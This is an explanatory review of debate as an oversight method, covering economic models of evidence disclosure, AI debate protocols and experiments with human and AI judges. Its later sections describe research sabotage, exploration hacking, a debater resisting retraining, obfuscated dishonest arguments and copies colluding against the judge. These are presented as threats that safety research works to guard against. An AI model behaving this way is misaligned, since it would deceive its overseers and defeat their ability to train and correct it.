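The judge's task is simplest when each argument is independent evidence about a single yes-or-no question. Bayes' rule then amounts to addition. The *strength* of an argument is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if one side is right than if the other is. With logarithms to base 2, an argument of strength 1 doubles the odds in favour of the side that shows it, and one of strength 3 multiplies them by eight. For two sides A and B,

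log-odds that A is right = prior log-odds + total strength A has shown − total strength B has shown.

Each side's best plan is to show its strongest arguments, whatever the other side does. The order of speaking makes no difference, so this kind of debate doesn't have the lamp's instability. The length of the debate can still decide the winner. Suppose A has arguments of strength 3, 1 and 1, B has three arguments of strength 2, and the judge starts undecided.

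| Rounds | A's total | B's total | Odds that A is right | Judge favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 to 1 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 to 1 | Neither |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 to 2 | B |

A debate favours the side with the best single argument when it is short and the side with more total evidence when it is longer. If these six arguments are all the evidence, the correct probability that A is right is one third, but a judge who stops after one round puts it at two thirds.

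The judge's error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the total weights of the evidence each side has not yet presented. After the first round, A still has arguments totalling 2 and B has arguments totalling 4, so her estimate is two units too favourable to A. If the remaining totals were equal, she could stop there and her estimate would be exactly right.

### When it is safe to stop

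If both sides present their strongest arguments first, the judge can limit how much the evidence she hasn't seen could add to either side's case. Each argument can then be no stronger than the previous one from the same side. If the side that is behind has just presented an argument of strength *s* and has *k* turns left, it can gain at most *ks*. Once its deficit is larger than that, the judge can end the debate without changing the winner.

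In the example, B is one unit behind after the first round but could gain up to 4 units in its two remaining turns, so the judge has to continue. If A had opened with an argument of strength 7, B would be five units behind and couldn't catch up.

This tells the judge who will win if the debate runs its full length, but that side isn't always right. To limit the risk of siding with a wrong winner, she also has to know how many pieces of evidence exist. Suppose there are ten, each side has shown three, and neither side's last argument shifted the base-2 log-odds by more than 1. The remaining four pieces can then shift the log-odds by at most 4, which changes the odds by at most a factor of 16. If she puts the odds at 20 to 1, she knows that the complete evidence supports the same side.

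Judges who decide by instinct when to end a debate sometimes stop too early. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, the judge did this in 25 percent of the wrongly judged debates, ending them after one round.

### Should the weak argument come first?

If the debate may end at any time, and the evidence is additive and of known strength, the best plan is to show the strongest argument first. This leaves a speaker at least as far ahead at every possible ending as any other order would.

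Chen and Olszewski (2014), in *Effective Persuasion*, find conditions under which the opener should start with the weaker argument. The follower should then answer a weak argument with a weak one and a strong argument with a strong one. Under these conditions, speakers value changes in the audience's belief relative to where it started, and each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. They are also loss averse, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

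These attitudes to gains and losses affect the choice when a speaker is unsure how the audience will respond to an argument. Suppose a weak argument moves the audience by 10 points and a strong one by 30, and each is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Each speaker has one weak and one strong argument, must use both, and can't tell how the audience is reacting. The first 30 points of any gain are worth 1 each, and further points are worth half as much. Losses count double.

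If the debate ends after the opening argument, a weak opening is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 to the opener, and a strong one is worth −15. If it ends after the reply, both speakers have the same average value, as follows.

| Opening argument | Weak reply | Strong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −5 | −13.75 |
| Strong | −13.75 | −11.25 |

The follower does best by matching the opener's argument with one of equal size. The two arguments then have an even chance of cancelling out and returning the audience to its starting belief, which a loss-averse speaker values. The opener expects a matching reply and therefore starts with the weak argument. In this example, every plan is worth the same if the debate reaches a third argument, so the choice depends only on the risk that the debate ends sooner.

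The advice depends a lot on these attitudes. A lawyer who wins or loses the whole case has no reason to prefer a small movement in the jury's belief to a large one unless it changes the chance of a favourable verdict. The advice better suits a candidate who would lose more support from a bad evening than they would gain from a good one. Chen and Olszewski find similar results for the choice between independent and correlated arguments.

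### Dividing attention between two advocates

Someone other than the judge may decide how much she hears from each side. For example, an editor can reserve space for two research groups, and a court can limit each party's time. Equal shares seem fair, but they can mean two different things.

In Cao and Sun's example, 9s are much rarer than 4s, so a judge who saw equal numbers of each arrived at 6.5 instead of the correct 5. She arrived at 5 when the two sides had equal opportunity to present evidence, with each slot tied in advance to one observation.

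This works only if unused slots stay empty. If advocates could give unused space to their best observations, the side that wants a high estimate would fill all its space with 9s and the other side would fill all its space with 4s. The estimate would again be 6.5, however many 9s the full evidence contained.

With more than two possible values, the advocates have to decide which observations help them, and this depends on what both sides show. Suppose all observations have equal weight, and the high side has 10, 7 and 2 while the low side has 8, 5 and 1. The high side shows 10 and 7, the low side shows 5 and 1, and the average is 5.75. Neither side can improve on this. The high side would lower the average by adding the 2 or withdrawing the 7, and the low side would raise it by adding the 8 or withdrawing the 5.

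Cao and Sun prove that every equilibrium of this game gives the same decision. The high side shows everything above that decision, and the low side shows everything below it. (Their judge also gives some weight to a fixed default value, which this example ignores.) The result holds for any finite set of evidence, provided both advocates know all of it. The editor can therefore predict how a given division of space will affect the decision without guessing which equilibrium the advocates will play.

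Giving one side more space can lead it to show less evidence and have more influence, which Cao and Sun call the representation paradox. If the extra space gives each of the high side's observations four times the weight of each of the low side's, the average of 10, 7, 5 and 1 rises to 7.4. The 7 is now below average, so the high side withdraws it, and the decision rises to 7.67.

Equal opportunity leads to the correct decision when both advocates draw many observations from the same population, however lopsided that population is. The average distance above the mean always equals the average distance below it, so the two selections offset each other. Selection still makes the judge's estimate less precise than if she saw everything. Its variance is about 25 percent larger when the observations are spread evenly over a range.

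If one side's evidence is more widely scattered, that side has more extreme results to choose from and should get less space, but the editor may not know which side that is. In another of Cao and Sun's examples, the true value is 6 with probability 0.8 and 4 otherwise. The high side's results are more scattered when the true value is 4, and the low side's when it is 6. Ideally, the high side would get 31 percent of the space when the true value is 4 and 69 percent when it is 6. An editor who has to choose in advance does best by giving the high side 61 percent, which leads to estimates of 4.48 and 5.87. Equal shares lead to estimates of 4.3 and 5.7 and raise the average squared error from 0.059 to 0.090.

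### Believing the display or correcting for it

Cao and Sun's judge does not need to be suspicious because the editor sets up the contest so that two biased selections cancel out. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) reach a similar conclusion about civil trials in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*. Their jury is prejudiced and treats selected evidence as a random sample, but it still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

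The bridge debate shows what can go wrong without such a balance. One advocate could have won by showing a single unsound joint, but it talked about paint instead. A judge who asked why would correctly conclude that there are no unsound joints. The same evidence leaves a trusting judge at 10 percent but takes a suspicious one to 100 percent.

Correcting for selection has limits, because some selections destroy the information. In an experiment by Farina and colleagues, a sender draws balls from an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow and wants the receiver to think it is red. The letter A appears on 45 percent of the balls in the red urn and 10 percent of those in the yellow urn. Suppose the sender can show three balls, and all three carry an A. A receiver who took them for a random sample would be 99 percent sure that the urn was red.

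Three As are still good evidence of a red urn if the sender chose them from ten balls. A sender with a red urn can find three As 90 percent of the time, while a sender with a yellow urn can do so only 7 percent of the time. If the sender chose them from fifty balls, those figures rise to nearly 100 percent and 89 percent. The receiver can then avoid being fooled by being only about 53 percent sure that the urn is red, but she can't work out which urn it is.

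However, giving the sender a little choice over what to show can help the receiver. Farina and colleagues calculate that if senders always show their best balls, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's estimate is 0.70 when the sender has exactly three balls, 0.85 with ten and 0.24 with fifty. When the sender has ten balls, the receiver can learn from what the sender couldn't find.

The people guessing in the experiment were somewhere between trusting and fully sceptical. When senders could show one ball and showed an A, the average guess was 0.82 if only one ball had been drawn and 0.64 if fifty had. Among equally favourable messages, having fifty balls to choose from lowered guesses by about 17 points, but the senders' actual behaviour justified a fall of about 26. This supports Cao and Sun's assumption that people correct too little, but not their simpler assumption that the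 judge does not correct at all.

Their main result, that extra space makes an advocate more selective, still holds if the judge partly corrects for empty slots by counting each one as a neutral observation with less weight than a real one. The effect disappears only if the judge gives empty slots full weight, because each advocate then compares its evidence with the neutral value, whatever its opponent shows.

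How an advocate responds to an opponent also depends on whether the judge corrects fully. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies two advocates who may each have a separate piece of evidence and whose payoffs change in proportion to the judge's belief. If showing evidence costs nothing, each advocate shows exactly what he would show alone, because his opponent's evidence doesn't change which message makes the most favourable impression. But in front of Cao and Sun's trusting judge, an opponent's evidence moves the average and so changes what is worth showing.

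The opponent matters again if showing evidence is expensive. Suppose the judge would put the probability of guilt at 50 percent if the prosecutor stayed silent and at 60 percent if he showed a document. This 10-point gain is just worth the cost of preparing the document. Now add a defence lawyer with evidence of her own. The prosecutor believes 60 percent is the right figure, so he expects that if he stays silent, her evidence will move the judge closer to it on average, say from 50 to 53 percent. His document would now gain him only 7 points, so he leaves it out. Kartik and colleagues find that the judge can end up worse off with two opposed advocates than with one.

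Penalties for hiding evidence have the opposite effect. In 2015 the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. An advocate who risks such a penalty hides evidence only if silence leaves the judge with too favourable an impression. Hiding is less attractive when he expects an opponent's evidence to correct that impression, so a second advocate always helps the judge.

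## What do these models imply for debate between AI systems?

In the economic models, the judge doesn't know the facts. If she could read both lawyers' files in the suspect's case, she would know the right verdict at once. In the theory of AI debate, which comes mostly from computer science, the judge may have all the facts and still not know the answer, because working it out takes more computation than she can do. For example, she could check any single clause of an enormous contract, but not every clause and every way the clauses interact.

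Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate with systems more capable than the judge, but few existed in 2018. They therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater ability. Such experiments are close to the economic models. Their results may not carry over to a debater who reasons better than the judge, because such a debater may have no document that settles the matter.

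### Which assumptions carry over?

In AI debate, the parts of a document or image that a debater reveals can serve as hard evidence. So can a reasoning step small enough for the judge to check, such as a sum, since she would reject a false one. Treating such steps as evidence stretches the economists' idea, and it is sound only if her checks are reliable. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics problems. In one honest argument they examined, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a small final step to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

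The results about shared evidence seem to apply to AI debate, because the debaters are often copies of one model and can receive the same documents. If full reports are also possible, D'Agostino and Seidmann's theorem would guarantee an equilibrium that reveals the complete evidence. But the theorem is about trials, and applying it to two copies of a model is an extrapolation. The copies may look up or work out different things during the debate. They also have the same blind spots, so neither will correct a mistake that both make. The theorem also requires advocates who want opposite verdicts, but two copies might both want to keep something from the judge.

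Models with full reports fit AI debate badly, because debate is meant for cases where the judge can't take everything in. Economic models in which each side has few arguments, or makes a claim for the other to refute, are a closer fit. Irving and colleagues also expect a debate to follow one line of argument and ignore the rest. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't discuss other considerations, such as the beaches. Following one line works when a single flaw is enough to defeat an argument. It is harder when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence.

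AI developers can commit to a judging rule more easily than a court can. Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, because human time is expensive. If the developers freeze that model, the debaters can learn its fixed rule by playing. But a fixed rule can still be bad. In the suspect's case, a frozen judge that convicted on the opportunity witness alone would keep convicting innocent men. Developers who retrain the judge to fix this give up some of the commitment.

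### Checking one step of a long argument

Irving and colleagues show how a judge can settle a question far beyond her own abilities. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below some limit. Alice gives a total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits that one, and they continue until a single number is left.

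There are 18 primes below 64. If Alice says 19, the debate might go as follows.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | Upper |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | Upper |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | Lower |
| 48 to 55 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | Lower |
| 48 to 51 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | Upper |
| 50 to 51 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | Upper |

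Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and rules for Bob. In total, the judge has done six small additions and one check. If Alice had told the truth, every count would have been right, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he chose.

Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all the numbers with up to 100 digits would take about 330 rounds. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a suitable debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. (A "reasonable" amount is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

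The judge needs to read very little of such a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. With about a million elementary steps, Bob needs 20 bits to identify one. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs it used, for a total of 23 bits. No protocol could do much better in general, because the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits when the answer depends on all *n* bits of input.

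This is refutation, as in the compensation case, and it works only if Bob knows where Alice's claim is false. The proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which ensures that he knows.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters have limits. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't give them the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of the number. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right.

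Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the flaw. In the terms of the economic models, evidence that refutes Alice exists but is in neither advocate's evidence set. If Bob had a factor, it would be excellent hard evidence, because anyone can check a division.

The judge can't simply rule against Alice whenever Bob says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct argument. Nor can the judge distinguish the two cases by checking a few steps, since those steps will almost certainly all be correct even if Alice's argument is dishonest.

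Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool anyone, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by their physics debates, in which dishonest debaters built arguments that looked like honest ones. A dishonest debater would choose a relevant subclaim that had about an even chance of being true even if the debater's answer was wrong, argue that it supported the answer, and repeat. After many such steps, the debater had probably assumed several false things, and nobody could easily say which. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw in it. The argument must therefore be either fairly short or robust enough that it takes many mistakes to make it wrong.

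### Writing everything out

One solution is to make Alice write out her complete argument, so that Bob has nothing left to work out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires an argument that people could check step by step if they had enough time. Bob can then check every step and point to a false one.

Under this protocol, the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. For example, developers training a model to draft contracts could show a human rater a few sentences from each contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for human judgments that vary at random. They add that after training, developers can run the debate without people and trust Alice's answer if Bob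 finds no flaw.

The drawback of such a debate is that the arguments are long. A programmer would have to explain why every part of the code works, including the parts nobody questions. Experts may also know many things that have no such written justification.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to short debates, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part, and in the last round human judgment settles how far off Bob was. Alice also earns or loses points along the way, depending on whether she correctly predicts inconsistencies between Bob's estimates in successive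 rounds.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one part is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says so, and gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each part a probability of 90 percent. These probabilities are consistent. If Alice picks a part and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Her obfuscation no longer helps her, because she can't find the flaw either.

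This is a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose all ten parts are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. He is completely wrong about the whole claim but only 10 points wrong about each part. With 100 parts, he could be only one point wrong about each. Alice can't gain much by exposing such small errors.

The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when the estimate for each part is wrong by at most ε, the estimate for the whole claim is wrong by at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small. An argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. But suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the result, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

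An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can find a stable argument whose parts it can answer correctly. Against a dishonest prover, the estimator can win on average with limited extra computation, even if the argument is unstable. An honest prover with only an unstable argument loses, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The protocol would exclude many mathematical proofs, in which one bad step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

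The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a few false answers. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on what the prover does, so training has to let the estimator adapt to her. And the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round, so each round can't have many parts. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it.

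### Making honesty a dominant strategy

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small mistakes, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one part at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that part. At the end, the judge checks the one small claim that is left.

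Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on some question support her, when in fact fewer than half do. Since at most 49 support her, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has a better than one in four chance of catching a false one by picking at random, without knowing anything about the papers. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could have been enough to change the majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50. The rules avoid this by making her lose for offering such a delicate argument.

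If checking a paper requires another debate of the same kind, Bob's chances of catching a false claim multiply across the layers. With three layers, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching one, so the debaters repeat the debate. After 293 repetitions, a false claim has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving, whereas checking the whole tree of arguments would involve about 970,000 claims. The repetitions don't put an honest Alice at risk, since she wins every time.

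Honesty is a *dominant strategy* here, meaning each debater's best plan whatever the other does. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't need to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying, and the guarantee covers every individual question. This should make training easier. But the protocol works for the same class of stable arguments as before, and Alice must still be able to answer every part correctly herself.

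Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without a new assumption. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and there are *d* layers, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions to human judgment. With a sensitivity of 4 and three layers, a checker that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least 63 questions. This total covers both Bob and the judge. It includes questions on which Bob only predicts what a person would say, so a person doesn't necessarily have to answer all 63.

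The lower bound treats human judgment as a black box, which one can question but not look inside. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, assume more structure and do without the second debater. They object to debate because it assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Their approach works if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of judgments are wrong, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic formula. Human judgment is unlikely to follow an algebraic formula, so the first condition, which is closely related to stability, seems more relevant in practice.

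### Will training find the equilibrium?

A debate protocol can reward honesty without producing honest models. Economists usually assume that players have already found their best strategies and know how the judge will decide. AI debaters have to learn both from verdicts alone.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning problem. In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The first debater names an answer and chooses between two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the second debater replies. With the other, the verdict depends on the reply. At first, neither debater knows which argument is which. If the first debater happens to combine the wrong answer with the argument that depends on the reply, and its opponent concedes, the wrong answer wins. The first debater then has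 no reason to change its choices. The first debater starts this way one time in four, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, although it hardly ever loses a debate.

The second debater's behaviour, though it looks foolish, is consistent with minimising losses in the worst case, since a debater facing unbeatable arguments loses every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues recommend training each debater to avoid only the losses it could have prevented. Even with this training, they construct a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. These constructed examples don't show how often real training fails. They also depend on the cooperating debaters wanting to learn the truth, which developers of AI debate can't take for granted.

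Errors by the judge add more to the learner's mistakes in this setting than errors in the data do in ordinary machine learning. If a good learner would make *d* mistakes with a reliable judge, *k* wrong verdicts can raise that number to something proportional to *k* × *d*. In the ordinary setting, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from *k* errors, the number of extra mistakes is roughly proportional to *k* alone.

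### From a good game to a safe system

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else developers would have to establish. Most of the paper's researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results.

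The developers would first have to show that training had brought the debaters close to the best play in the debate game. The main danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain good strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score barely falls, she was probably not avoiding stronger strategies.

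The developers would then have to show that good play leads to mostly correct answers. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, as well as stability and human judgments without large systematic errors. Random errors should average out over training, but debaters could learn to exploit a consistent bias. The sketch also relies on a model that imitates human judges, which is another possible source of error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some reason to worry about such substitutes. A dishonest debater might also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by saving a copy of the debater and letting the opponent question it later, but prover-estimator debate has no such safeguard.

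Good behaviour also has to continue after training. Buhl and colleagues propose debating every answer the agent gives after deployment and regularly retraining it on the results. The agent will still make some mistakes, so it must work in a setting where a few mistakes can't do great harm. Their example is an agent that works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out one research paper, and is then reset. The company uses the paper only if it passes every debate in a series.

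They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The argument also covers only honesty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules and say only true things can still disclose unwanted information in what they write.

### Questions for economists

UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists cheap talk, Milgrom's work on verifiable disclosure, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's work on persuasion as sources of ideas for AI debate. Its research questions include under what assumptions debate fails when debaters choose strategically what to reveal, and whether limiting the form of their messages would make them reveal more.

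In the economic models, a prosecutor wants a conviction both before and after the trial, but training can change what an AI debater wants. A debater that knows it is in training may choose its arguments partly to avoid being changed, even if that means losing. The debate would then no longer be zero-sum, and results that depend on the debaters having opposed interests wouldn't apply.

The agenda also includes the question of what it means for two AI models to be independent. Economists usually treat advocates as separate people and examine collusion as a special case. It is less clear that two copies of one model are separate parties.

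### Several misaligned advisers

Competition may help even if nobody can build a single trustworthy adviser. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which favours good outcomes for patients but also a particular company's drugs.

Suppose there are two such systems and two drugs, and drug B would be worth 5 points more to the patient than drug A. Each system values the patient's health as the doctor does, but adds 10 points if she prescribes its own company's drug and subtracts 10 if she prescribes the other. If she is about to prescribe A, a switch to B would make A's system lose 15 points and B's system gain 25, so B's system has a reason to tell her the truth. The two biases cancel out, so the average change for the systems equals the patient's gain of 5. Whenever a different choice would be better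 for the patient, at least one system would therefore benefit from helping the doctor make it.

Collina and colleagues prove a general version. The advisers commit to how they will answer before they learn the facts of a case, as the prosecutor did in Bayesian persuasion, and the user knows these commitments. Suppose some weighted average of the advisers' goals matches the user's own goals to within ε, apart from a constant, and a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to her best decision. Then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that perfect adviser.

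The condition fails if all the advisers lean the same way. If every adviser preferred expensive drugs, no average of their goals would match the doctor's, and adding more advisers with that preference wouldn't help. Several copies of one model are therefore no better than a single copy for this purpose.

Collina and colleagues present their model as an extension of AI debate to advisers who care about what the user does rather than about winning. But their theorem doesn't cover the debate games described so far. The advocates in those games give no weight to the truth, so no average of their goals can match the goal of a judge who wants to be right. Such a judge still needs evidence the advocates can't fake or claims she can check.

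## What have experiments with human and AI judges found?

Most experiments on AI debate show what an opposing advocate adds by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer unopposed. In the standard version, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser is right half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats consultancy as a stand-in for the usual way of training AI systems, in which people reward the answers they like best.

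### Stories the judge can't read

Early experiments closely resembled a debate game with verifiable evidence. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but the debaters could show her certified quotations from it. They could choose misleading passages but couldn't make up quotations.

Debate didn't make judges more accurate in the first experiments, which had only one or two turns and less access to the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* then found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were people, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and others found the same with AI debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the benefit seems to have come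 from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. One would expect this from the economic models, because these judges already had all the evidence.

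### People who already have an opinion

The judge in a debate game starts from correct prior probabilities, but real people often start from strong and mistaken opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The advocates were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with reference material to cite, and participants could question them over three rounds.

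Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancies, in which they heard from only one adviser. Splitting the consultancy results by whether the adviser was right shows why consultancy did not help.

| The lone adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges who agreed with it beforehand | Judges who agreed with it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
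| The truth | 218 | 62 percent | 84 percent |
| A falsehood | 230 | 39 percent | 63 percent |

The adviser raised judges' agreement with it by 22 points when it was right and about 24 when it was wrong, so on balance they learned nothing from it. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would have discounted its advice far more than these judges did.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies. Sceptics were also 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

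Judges were also less overconfident after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so with a lone adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50 percent.

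*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger study, with 507 people and ten topics that few of them knew much about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with the right general belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

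People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent right, while people who talked to a lone adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group's low starting point gave it more room to improve, and its final accuracy isn't clearly better than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give each final figure a margin of error of about 10 points.

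The researchers also combined people's answers into group votes. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it, and that of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate together did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

### When the judge can see everything

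Elasky and colleagues returned to problems the judge can see in full. A strong AI model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

They score the judge separately on correct answers and on wrong ones, and average the two scores. For correct answers, a hit is a correct answer the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong one it accepts, and a miss is a correct one it rejects. The score, called F1, is

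F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The score for wrong answers works the same way, with rejecting in place of accepting. If 70 percent of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 70 percent. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so the average of the two scores is 0.41.

Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. The last two columns of the table below show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

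| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88 percent | 91 percent |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 percent | 98 percent |
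| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82 percent | 31 percent |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67 percent | 53 percent |

The third gain is the least certain, because it falls to 7.3 points with simpler instructions to the judge.

The gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the pattern. On the coding problems, Qwen3.5-122B could solve 74 percent alone and its judge 65 percent. The two gpt-oss models could solve 68 and 59 percent, almost the same gap, yet debate helped the first judge and not the second. Elasky and colleagues find two other differences between the pairs. Where debate helped, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own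 checking when it had a critic.

This is a useful amendment to the theory of refutation. In Lipman and Seppi's model, the judge recognises a refutation when she sees one. A critic that finds an input on which a program fails gives such a judge something close to hard evidence, because anyone can trace what the program does with that input. But if the judge doesn't trace it, the claim "this fails on an empty list" is cheap talk.

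Where debate helped, most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. The critic's first message was enough to produce this benefit. Letting both sides argue further changed at most 6 percent of verdicts and made no measurable difference to accuracy. On the coding problems, judges still did worse with a second consultant in place of the critic than with debate.

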